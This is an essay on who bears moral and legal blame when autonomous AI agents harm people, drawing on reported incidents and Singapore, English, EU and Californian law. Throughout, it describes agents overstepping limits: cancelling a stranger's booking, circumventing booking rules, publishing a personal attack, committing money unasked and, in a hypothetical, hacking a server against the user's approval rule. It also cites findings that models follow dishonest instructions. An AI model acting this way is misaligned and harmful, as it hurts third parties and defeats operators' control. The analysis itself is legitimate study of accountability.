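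Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Bird asked about the waiting list, which matters for blame. The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts it before, while Tidy and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* put it after. The agent wrote that it had "tested" the cancellation, which fits either order.

The story also depends heavily on Bird, who has since deleted his blog post about it and declined to speak to the BBC. Some commenters on Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) doubted the story because Bird has a financial interest in AI. Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026) issued a public notice about the case the day after the ABC's report, but cited that report as its source.

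### The rejected code

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, submitted a change to matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Willison (2026) describes the change as a possible minor speed improvement, on a task labelled "good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. It had searched his past contributions and put together a story about his supposed hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

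The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his site, The Shamblog. The operator had told an OpenClaw agent to find and fix faults in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. On hearing that it had been badly received, they told the agent to "act more professional" and, without explaining why, left it running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder reports that the operator also apologised, though Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted.

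OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which is part of its standing instructions. Rathbun's file described the agent as a programming god that should not "stand down" when it was right. The file's only firm rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and it allowed everything else. The operator said they didn't know when some of these lines had appeared, because the agent could edit the file.

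Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. If the operator ordered the attack, the case is misuse. The harder question of blame arises only if the operator's account is broadly true.

### A sponsorship agreed overnight

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarises a case the New York Times reported in March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. In the end he paid nearly 4,000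 euros to attend.

Here the operator bore most of the loss, but the businessman had also spent time negotiating with what looked like a real sponsor, and got a deal that Heyneman could not honour.

### The responsibility gap

All three operators could say that they neither wanted nor foresaw the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, this defence can work for everyone involved.

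Matthias starts from the common view that we can fairly blame people only for what they control, which means they must know enough about what is happening and be able to change it. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets both conditions. If a lift drops, we can blame the engineer who wrote a faulty rule or the owner who ignored the weight limit. But a learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so its maker can't predict what it will do after months of use, and its operator may not be able to predict or correct it either. In that case nobody is left to blame, since the machine is not a person. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

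Today's agents fit this description only in part. The model's parameters normally stay the same while an operator uses it, but the text around it changes, including its memories, the web pages it reads and files such as SOUL.md. Rathbun comes closest to Matthias's learning machine, because the agent may have written some of the lines in SOUL.md that led to the attack. But the file was short and in plain English, and it included an instruction to tell the user about any change. The operator could have read it in a minute or two, whereas nobody can read a neural network's parameters that way.

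Matthias also looks for control at the moment of the harm. Heyneman had none then because he was asleep, but he had some the evening before.

### What the operator chose beforehand

A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but we still blame them for getting into the car. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows the blame back to an earlier choice the person controlled. An agent's operator likewise chooses its goal, the accounts and tools it can use, and the actions it must ask about first.

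Tracing doesn't require the operator to have predicted the exact harm. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an OpenClaw agent that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Few people would have predicted that mistake, but anyone who gives software a wallet can foresee that it might send too much. A $1,000 limit on transfers would have stopped this payment, whatever caused the mistake.

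This reasoning has a limit, because almost any harm is foreseeable if described generally enough, and an operator who had to guard against all of it could never use an agent. Yao argues similarly that, in law, knowing agents sometimes go wrong helps to show that people should take care, but doesn't settle how to divide the fault when several people could have taken more care.

A fairer standard compares the effort a precaution takes with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an agent asks for approval only before it spends money, publishes something, affects another person or does anything it can't undo. If that happens five times a day and each answer takes ten seconds, the operator spends about five hours a year on it. That is little work to keep the agent from cancelling strangers' bookings. Approvals would take much more time if the agent also asked before opening every web page, and the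 operator would probably start approving requests without reading them. Yao, who wants agents to ask before high-risk actions, accepts that users may get used to the prompts.

Tracing leaves a puzzle about luck. Suppose 1,000 people give their agents the same permissions and the same vague request, and one agent removes a stranger from a waiting list. All 1,000 people took the same risk, so they seem equally careless, but only one of them has to answer to the stranger.

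A person may have to answer for an outcome without being guilty of it. In *Moral Luck* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We wouldn't call him guilty, but we'd think something was wrong with him if he felt no more about it than a bystander would. Similarly, an operator whose agent has harmed someone should find out what happened, tell that person, repair what they can and stop it from happening again. They owe this even if they took every sensible precaution, and even where Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame.

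An operator who repairs the damage but denies all fault won't satisfy every victim. Some want the operator to admit doing wrong, and they are right to want that if the operator was careless.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. AI agents raise the same problem. In the gym case, the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* lists Bird as the deployer and both Anthropic and Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, as developers. It also lists the gym's booking software among the systems involved.

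Each of them can blame somebody else for the stranger losing their place, and can give a true reason. Bird didn't create the flaw, and the booking company didn't send the cancellation. Anthropic trained the model but doesn't make OpenClaw, and Steinberger didn't choose the task.

When an agent acts unasked, it can be harder to tell who did what. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, which lists accountability among the software's ethical problems, describes a user who asks for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. In more advanced uses, the agent may also carry out items on the list, such as sending follow-up messages. Suppose one of those messages goes to the wrong client and reveals a price. The model may have misread a conversation, or the recipient may have been set by a skill that a stranger wrote. In a shared installation, something another user wrote last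 week may have stayed in the agent's memory. The operator may also have allowed the agent to send messages when they only wanted a list. Without a good log, nobody could tell which of these happened.

But finding one person to blame doesn't make another less to blame. If two employees each forget to lock one of two doors and a burglar needs both unlocked, neither is less careless because the other forgot too. The booking company was careless whatever Bird did, and its carelessness doesn't excuse any of his.

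Most people assume that a booking system won't let them cancel someone else's place, just as they assume a bank won't let them empty someone else's account. An operator who relies on that assumption has less reason to expect his agent to cancel someone's place, so he is less to blame than one who knows the protection isn't there.

Operators can also make the problem worse. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so none of the providers saw everything the agent was doing. Whatever the motive, this left the operator as the only person who could have watched all of it, which makes it hard for the operator to plead that too many people were involved.

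### What people ask for when they can be vague

Someone who wants a result but doesn't want to ask for anything dishonest can also give an agent a broad goal and not look closely at how it gets there. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people do this. Their 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

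The main task was to report the result of a die roll. Higher reports earned more money, so participants could gain by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants had a program report for them and instructed it in different ways. Some wrote an explicit rule for each number, such as reporting a two as a two, and about 75% of them were honest. Others set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, without telling the program what to report, and only 12% to 16% of them were honest. Cheating also increased when people picked the data used to train the program. Delegation increased cheating whether it was required or optional.

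The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. People did not consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of humans, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions in roughly 60% to 95% of cases, compared with roughly 25% to 40% for humans. A human assistant's reluctance is a safeguard that the person giving orders may not know about, and it was much weaker in these models. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current ones.

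These results suggest that giving a vague instruction isn't necessarily innocent. Far more people were willing to turn the dial to profit than to ask the program to lie, although turning the dial was hardly more subtle, since lying was the only way to increase the profit. Someone who tells an agent to get them to the front of a queue and doesn't ask how may not be innocent either.

Participants in the die task knew exactly what the dishonest option was and how much they would gain from it, so the results don't show that everyone who gives a vague instruction secretly wants the agent to cheat. Most requests to agents can succeed honestly, and people keep them brief because not having to spell everything out is the point of having an assistant. A useful test is whether the operator stood to gain from the misconduct and could see that the goal would be hard to reach without it.

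The study also found that general reminders about ethics did little to stop the models from cheating. Explicitly banning the particular kind of cheating in the user's instructions worked best, though it usually didn't eliminate the problem. Rathbun's rule against being an asshole was also very general. Graham Barlow, a TechRadar journalist quoted by The Next Web, now ends every agent prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. In the gym case, that instruction would have prevented both the early bookings and the cancellation if the agent had followed it.

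### Three operators, three degrees of blame

Heyneman seems the least to blame. He asked for something people legitimately ask human assistants to arrange, and no sensible assistant would have promised $31,000 without checking. He gained nothing from the agent's mistake. He was unwise to leave the agent to negotiate overnight without telling it not to agree to any payment. But he mostly risked his own money, which people usually call imprudent rather than wrong. He owed the businessman a prompt admission that he couldn't pay.

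Whether Bird is to blame depends on what he knew when he asked about the waiting list. Security researcher Florian Roth argued, according to The Next Web, that it's misleading to call this an agent running loose, because Bird had asked to move up when the system offered no legitimate way to do that. Bird also had reason to be cautious because the agent had just told him that it had got round the gym's limit on early bookings. Someone whose human assistant reported that would have good reason to expect more rule-breaking if they asked for another favour.

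In Bird's defence, he asked whether something was possible rather than ordering it, and he says he never intended to take anyone's place. If the ABC's order of events is right, the agent had cancelled the booking before he asked. In that case his question didn't cause the harm, although it still suggests that the early bookings hadn't worried him much. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget pointed out that AI companies sell agents by showing them booking things, and wondered whether Bird was supposed to specify that the agent book a class without hacking.

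Bird therefore deserves some blame, but not much. He could have stopped after the first report and told the agent to stay within the gym's rules. Afterwards he tried to reverse the cancellation and had the flaw reported, which is more than many people would have done. He could also have given the gym the stranger's user ID, which he had from the agent, and the gym could probably have used it to restore the stranger's place.

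Rathbun's operator deserves the most blame, even on their own account of events. They set up an agent to argue with strangers and publish under its own name, gave it combative instructions, and had nobody reading its posts. They could not have predicted an attack on Shambaugh in particular, but anyone familiar with the internet could have foreseen that the agent might insult somebody. Holding each post as a draft until the operator had read it would have taken a few minutes a day.

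The operator also can't use the responsibility gap to excuse anything that happened after they found out what the agent had done. They could have removed the post or switched the agent off, but instead they sent it a short note about professionalism. Shambaugh suspects that they were too interested in the experiment to end it. If so, the operator chose to let the agent's harm continue.

### Do warnings make an operator more to blame?

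All of these operators could have known that agents were unreliable. A week before Willison wrote about the attack on Shambaugh, Bloomberg's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (5 February 2026) quoted Steinberger as saying OpenClaw was "simply not done yet". Andrew Lee, founder of the agent service Tasklet, told CBS News that agents were "fundamentally hard to trust" and that his company didn't recommend using them for shopping.

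Warnings like these weaken Matthias's argument that operators are excused because nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. An operator who knows the machine is unpredictable has a reason to take precautions, just as people keep an unfamiliar dog on a lead in a playground because they don't know what it will do.

But a warning that agents may behave unexpectedly doesn't tell a shop owner which setting to change. If such a warning made the owner responsible for everything that followed, a company could sell a dangerous product and shift all the blame to its customers with one sentence on the download page. That would be especially unfair when the same industry advertises agents as ready to run people's lives. A developer who knows the risk well enough to warn people can also consider a safer default, such as having the agent ask before it publishes anything.

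A warning should add to an operator's blame to the extent that it describes a risk they were actually running and a precaution they could have taken. Advice to keep an agent away from payments is specific enough to count against someone who then gives it a credit card. A statement that the software is unfinished counts for less, although it should discourage people from leaving the agent unsupervised for days. Blame also depends on who received the warning. Bird worked with AI professionally and could be expected to know more than a retired teacher trying OpenClaw for the first time.

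A person who chooses to ignore a safeguard is more to blame than one who never had it. Yao suggests that users may take on more of the fault if they knowingly switch an agent to autonomous mode after a clear and specific explanation of the risk. But Yao adds that letting an agent send replies without approval doesn't give it permission to make up damaging claims about people. That seems morally right too, since a person can agree to one risk without agreeing to every risk that comes with it.

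The most useful warnings in these cases came from the agents' activity. Bird learned about the early bookings before he asked about the waiting list, and Rathbun's operator heard about the angry reaction while the post was still online. Heyneman had no such warning until morning. General warnings will also matter more as cases like these become widely known. For example, someone who asks an agent in December 2026 to get them into a full class has less excuse than Bird had in April, at least if they have heard what happened to the person at the top of the waiting list in his case.

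## Who is legally liable for a small operator's agent?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because software isn't a legal person and can't own money or appear in court. Anyone an agent harms has to claim against a human or a company. A tribunal in British Columbia swiftly rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for misleading statements by a chatbot on its website, according to *Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons to the risks of agents in Australia.

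It is harder to decide who has to pay, and on what legal ground. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, brought together more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and set out their views in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). In England, Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. English courts don't have to follow this statement, but judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

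Most of the Singapore group and the English taskforce thought existing law could handle many or most cases. Some American commentators are less confident. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the law has essential gaps, especially for model developers. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) attributes much of the scholarly doubt to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive.

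### Alice's midnight booking

The Singapore group tested its views on an invented case. Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that can operate a web browser. Y warns in its terms of use that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. Alice, a customer, keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored by a cloud company, Z. She tells the agent to ask her before it buys anything, opens sensitive data or takes any high-impact action.

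One night Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks Z's servers to get her document. The hack keeps Z offline longer and exposes other customers' files, which criminals use to steal those customers' identities and money. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed the hack as high-impact and would have asked Alice first, but concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

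Z and its customers have no relevant contract with Alice, so their most likely claim is in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. They would have to prove that Alice owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage that isn't too remote. American claimants must show that their case is more than 50% likely to be true, according to Lawfare.

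### Was anybody careless?

Singapore courts decide whether a defendant owed a victim a duty of care by asking whether harm was foreseeable, whether the two were closely enough connected, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The group agreed that carelessness by any of the businesses, or by Alice, could foreseeably harm Z. But it doubted that Y was closely enough connected to Z, because a duty to Z might amount to a duty to everyone on the internet. California's existing law is broader and makes every person responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) notes. A small operator whose agent writes directly to the victim is also easier to connect to the harm than a distant software company.

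A breach is a failure to do what a reasonable person would have done. The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", since Y sells its agent to the general public. She wrote a sensible safeguard, and expecting her to watch the agent all night would defeat the point of having one. Y could have tested whether the agent followed instructions and whether it broke the law, and could have let users approve its actions. The model developer could have trained the model to refuse illegal acts and disclosed where that training was weak. The supplier of the browser tool probably did nothing wrong, because its tool only carried out the clicks the model generated.

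The shop owner with an OpenClaw agent is in a different position from Alice because nobody sold them a finished assistant. They chose the model, installed the skills, gave the agent their passwords and decided when it must ask for permission, so they did much of Y's job as well as Alice's. A court could reasonably expect more of someone who assembles an agent than of someone who buys one, but it could also decide that a shopkeeper following an installation guide is still a non-technical user.

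One test of reasonable care, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent:

a precaution is reasonable if its cost < the fall in the chance of harm × the size of the harm

At $20 an hour, the five hours a year of approvals in the earlier example cost $100. If approvals cut the yearly chance of a $5,000 loss from 4% to 1%, they prevent $150 of expected harm, so skipping them looks careless. Skipping them looks defensible if they cut the chance only from 2% to 1%, which prevents $50. This test is hard to apply because nobody has good figures for how often agents cause harm or how much approvals help.

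### Proving the cause

Claimants also have to prove that the breach caused their loss, which may be the hardest part with agents. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that faulty training caused a harmful act, a 35% chance that a badly written skill did, and a 25% chance that the operator's settings did. Somebody was probably at fault, but no defendant passes the 50% threshold for proof. English courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation when several people have each breached a duty and contributed to one harm. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do the same for AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). But this wouldn't help a claimant when one unidentified fault did all the damage.

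Alice's agent noted her instruction and overrode it, so a better-worded one might not have helped. A user who had written no safeguard at all could likewise argue that their carelessness made no difference. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why it acted, so a court would need to be careful about relying on it.

The Singapore group split over how serious this problem is. Some thought courts could manage it as they manage other technical disputes, while others thought the difficulty of proof and the gap in information made AI different. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, points out that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the software, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That works when the rule is clear, as it is for hacking a server, but the rule on how strongly a blog post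 may criticise someone is less clear.

### The type of harm and the way it happened

Courts in England and Singapore hold a careless defendant liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, but the defendant need not have been able to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps by an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

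This distinction matters a great deal for agents because operators can rarely predict the steps an agent will take. If courts held operators liable only when they could have foreseen those steps, almost any operator could escape liability by arguing that the agent was unpredictable. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it must have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money.

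The result depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. In Alice's case, "financial loss" is foreseeable, but "identity theft after a break-in at a cloud company" arguably isn't, at least for an assistant that books classes. Some of the Singapore group argued that because everyone knows agents do unexpected things, the unexpected is foreseeable. The paper accepts that this was arguable but says foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm, because liability would otherwise have almost no limit.

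The English taskforce is firmer, and considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Each published incident makes it harder to argue that similar acts were unforeseeable.

Even so, everyone in Alice's case may have taken reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the loss with Z and its customers.

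### Agents, employees and contracts

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for somebody else, called the principal. Principals are generally liable for what their agents do within their authority, and employers for what their staff do at work. The taskforce rejects treating an AI agent as an employee for this purpose. An employer is liable for a wrong that the employee is also liable for, and software can't be liable for anything. A claim against the operator therefore has to rest on the operator's own duty or agreement.

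An exception applies to duties that a person can't delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable if an AI harmed a patient, even if using the AI wasn't negligent. A small clinic with a similar duty could also be liable.

The comparison could also help operators more than it should. Employers usually aren't liable when an employee goes off "on a frolic of their own", and principals usually aren't liable for acts outside their agent's authority. An operator might want to use the same defence. Mallesons advises organisations to assume they will be liable for what their AI agents do.

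An agent may also agree to a contract its operator never wanted. The closest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision from Singapore about trading programs that followed fixed rules. After a technical failure at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold Ethereum at about 250 times the market rate. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades because the programmer hadn't known of any mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen the price as an obvious error.

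Neither approach would clearly release Heyneman from the Davos sponsorship that the agent agreed to. A fee of 24,000 Swiss francs isn't absurd for such an event, so the businessman had little reason to suspect a mistake. But a court would first have to decide whether giving software an email account and a vague task authorises it to commit its operator to that much money.

Contracts also shift risk to the smallest party. A model developer can write terms that make users responsible for everything, and OpenClaw's free licence offers the software "as is" and excludes liability for claims or damages. A stranger harmed by the agent never accepted those terms and can still sue the operator, who did accept them and may be unable to recover the money from anyone else. Some countries limit unfair terms, as Singapore does through its Unfair Contract Terms Act, and the Singapore group wanted more study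 of how far disclaimers should apply.

### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao tries to make the division of fault more predictable by looking at how the person and the AI worked together. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In **pure tool use**, a person directs each step, as with a text editor. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In **collaborative planning**, the person sets a goal and the AI works out how to reach it, or the AI gives advice and the person acts on it. Yao compares the user who sets a goal with someone who hires an independent contractor, and the user who follows advice with a professional who relies on a consultant.
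- In **autonomous drift**, the AI swaps the person's goal for another. Yao compares this with an employee's frolic, so the user is no longer liable and the developer answers for a defective design.

A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would use the agent's log to determine whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals connected that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. On this test, the Davos sponsorship counts as collaborative planning because it was a means to Heyneman's goal, even though he never authorised it. Yao would assign responsibility mainly to whoever built an agent that could promise large payments without a spending limit or a confirmation step.

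Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Under it, an agent should get confirmation before any high-risk action, show its sources and uncertainty when it gives advice, check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. A court could check for these features without judging whether a neural network had behaved reasonably. A missing or selective log would count against whoever controlled the logging.

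Yao divides the attack on Scott Shambaugh into three stages. The first was collaborative planning, when the operator told the agent to fix software and blog about it. The second moved towards drift, when the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack. In the third, the agent published the post without review, and the main question became why the system allowed it. In Yao's view, the operator's share of liability grows with the freedom they deliberately gave the agent, and also if they overlooked signs of trouble. The main liability could still fall on a developer or deployer whose system let an agent publish damaging claims without detailed permissions or a review step.

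This doesn't settle who is liable, because it's unclear who the developer was. The operator combined a free framework with models from several companies, wrote at least some of the agent's instructions and gave it somewhere to publish. If whoever built an agent with too few limits is liable, the operator bears much of the liability. The contractor comparison fits a customer who buys a finished product much better than someone who assembles one at home. The operator would probably also control the log.

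For defamation, the English taskforce suggests that people count as publishers of an AI's statement if they took part in publishing it or authorised it. According to Mishcon de Reya, this is more likely if they reviewed the text beforehand or deployed the AI to publish statements in the course of business. Rathbun's operator says they did no review, and blogging about software repairs may not have been a business. An English court might therefore find it harder to treat them as the publisher than someone who had checked the post and missed the problem. But they did set the agent up to blog, which could amount to authorising its posts, and the lack of review would count against them in a negligence claim.

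### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers a person running one agent at home as well as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The law doesn't make any of them automatically liable. A claimant must still prove negligence or another ground, and defendants can offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". An operator can't argue that the agent, rather than the operator, caused the harm, but can argue that it took every sensible precaution and that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm.

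California's ban complicates Yao's comparison with an employee's frolic, because a user who says "my agent abandoned my goal, so I'm not liable" comes close to the banned defence. The user would have to recast it as a claim about foreseeability or the developer's share of the fault. How much that helps depends on how strictly courts read the law.

### Crimes that need a guilty mind

Misuse is the easiest case. A person who tells an agent to steal is responsible for the theft, much as if they had used any other tool. Criminal law is harder to apply when an agent causes harm that nobody asked for, because crimes such as hacking usually require intent or knowledge. Alice never meant to enter Z's servers, and the agent has no intent in law that could be attributed to her.

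An operator could still become criminally liable by learning what an agent is doing and deliberately letting it continue. Other evidence, such as messages to a friend or a history of similar requests, might also reveal an intention that a vague instruction concealed. The rest of the law on crimes of carelessness is patchy and varies between countries.

If an outsider hijacks the agent, the outsider is the obvious person to pursue. The English taskforce thinks someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for its misuse by a bad actor, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse they could and should have stopped. An operator who exposed OpenClaw's gateway to the whole internet might be liable under that exception, since the default setting would have kept it private. An operator who fell for a convincing malicious skill would have a better defence.

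### Products, volunteers and people who modify them

Under product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses from AI. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is much broader, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the software's developer as a manufacturer.

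The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a volunteer who maintains a framework without pay. If a company builds the volunteer's code into a product it sells, the company can be liable for a defect in that code, but the volunteer isn't. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial even if the software is free of charge, as IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) points out. A model developer that gives away a model to attract paying customers might also struggle to claim the exemption.

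People who modify a product take over the manufacturer's liability if they substantially change it outside the manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. A firm that strips the refusals from an open-weight model and sells the result would probably qualify, but a student who strips them for private use would not. It is less clear whether a shop qualifies if it alters a model and uses it only for its own invoices. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as putting a new product into service.

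The directive's limits on which damage counts matter even more for small operators' agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial losses don't qualify. Z couldn't claim, and its customers couldn't recover money stolen through identity theft, although they could claim if the agent had destroyed their family photographs. The rules also don't cover a lost place on a waiting list, an unwanted sponsorship bill, or a hostile blog post, unless the post causes its target medically recognised harm.

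### A hosted model or an altered download

Whether the operator uses a hosted model or an open-weight one affects who could have prevented the harm, and so who is worth suing. The table gives likely outcomes under ordinary negligence law for harm that nobody asked the agent to cause. No court has yet ruled on these combinations.

| | Hosted model with a free framework | Open-weight model that the operator altered |
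|---|---|---|
| Operator | Main defendant, for the goal, the permissions and the supervision | Main defendant, and also responsible for the alteration |
| Model developer | Possible share, since it trained the model and could have refused requests | Smaller share, since it couldn't see or stop the agent |
| Volunteer framework maintainer | Small share at most, for example for a dangerous default setting | The same |

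A developer that hosts its own model has more chances to prevent harm, but it isn't necessarily required to catch every bad step, since it may see only part of the agent's work. The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee.

If the case involved an altered model, the dispute would centre on whether the alteration caused the harm. An expert could test this by giving the original and altered models the same task 50 times each in a closed environment. If the original hacked the server in 2 runs and the altered model in 30, the alteration probably caused the harm. If both did so in 30, the operator could argue that the model was already dangerous when they downloaded it. The developer might reply that it had warned against this use, and the claimant might answer that the developer knew how easily people remove safeguards. That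 is a strong argument that the harm was foreseeable, but the claimant would still have to overcome the taskforce's reluctance to blame developers for what others do with their models.

Volunteers who give away agent software face the least legal risk. They don't choose the agent's task, usually have no contact with the victim and can't see the agent at work. Making them pay for every misuse of their code would also discourage people from writing it. But giving software away doesn't automatically cancel a duty of care, and the volunteers' licence doesn't bind strangers harmed by an agent, because it binds only the people who accept it.

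### Should whoever runs the model always pay?

Strict liability would avoid most disputes over whether the operator was careless. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes treating an AI's actions as if whoever deployed it had taken them. Google would be responsible for the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own machines, just as a private individual would be for running DeepSeek at home or on a rented machine. The rule would also cover crimes, and courts would ask whether the AI had intent.

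Strict liability gives the victim one obvious defendant. Commenters also argued that it would encourage companies to look for dangers, whereas negligence law can punish a company for finding a risk and releasing the model anyway. Strict liability affects both whether people run an agent and how carefully they run it. Suppose an agent saves a shop $600 a year but, even with every sensible precaution, causes strangers an average of $800 of harm a year. Under negligence law, the careful owner pays nothing and keeps the agent running, but under strict liability the owner would expect to lose $200 a year and switch it off.

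The proposal works less well for small operators. It is meant to make the party best able to prevent harm responsible, but someone who downloads DeepSeek can't retrain it and may have no idea how it will behave. They can restrict its permissions, monitor it or not use it. The rule would also treat similar people very differently, because it applies only to those who deploy the AI themselves. If a shop owner used hosted Claude, Anthropic would apparently be responsible, while a neighbour who gave the same instruction to a downloaded model would be liable for everything.

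The part on criminal liability is the weakest. One commenter said that if a dog bites someone, it is reasonable to make the owner pay for the stitches, but "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim on purpose. A company usually pays a fine, whereas an individual could go to prison. The author agreed that the law should be more lenient with individuals. Another commenter expected individuals to set up limited companies just to avoid the risk. Civil liability could compensate victims without these problems, as long as the operator had money.

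Strict liability could also rest on older law about dangerous activities and things. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger. American courts call such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. In England and Singapore, the related rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a case about a burst reservoir, covers dangerous things that escape from someone's land. Some of the Singapore group found it useful to compare a runaway agent to such an escape, but others objected to calling agents dangerous.

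The comparison gets weaker as agents get cheaper and more people use them. Cars kill many people, but courts generally don't treat driving as abnormally dangerous, because almost everyone drives. If millions of shops run agents, an ordinary invoicing agent will look much more like a car than a tiger. An agent that searches other people's systems for flaws might still count as abnormally dangerous. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

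The Singapore group also considered how strict liability might apply in Alice's case. Z could sue any one of a defined set of parties, such as the model developer, Y and the deployer, who would then divide the cost according to their responsibility. Lawmakers could name one of them to pay first. Victims would avoid the technical dispute, but the defendants might still argue about it for years. Some members worried that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market, that users would take less care if others always paid, and that careful developers would pay the same as careless ones. Others replied that even a careful developer knows agents are unpredictable and chooses to release them.

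The group discussed compromises, including a cap on damages, strict liability for high-risk uses only, and a rule that presumes fault until the defendant disproves it. Presuming fault would suit small operators better than full strict liability, because a shop owner could avoid paying by showing that they had kept a log, limited the agent's permissions and required approvals. An owner who had deleted the log probably couldn't show this.

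### Working out the gym case

Andrew Bird's agent acted in Melbourne, so Australian law would most likely apply. Mallesons knew of no Australian case about liability for AI agents when it wrote its guide. The stranger whose place the agent cancelled would have difficulty suing in negligence, which compensates damage, because losing a free place on a waiting list may not count as damage. Suppose instead that the gym had spent $2,000 checking its bookings and sued everyone involved.

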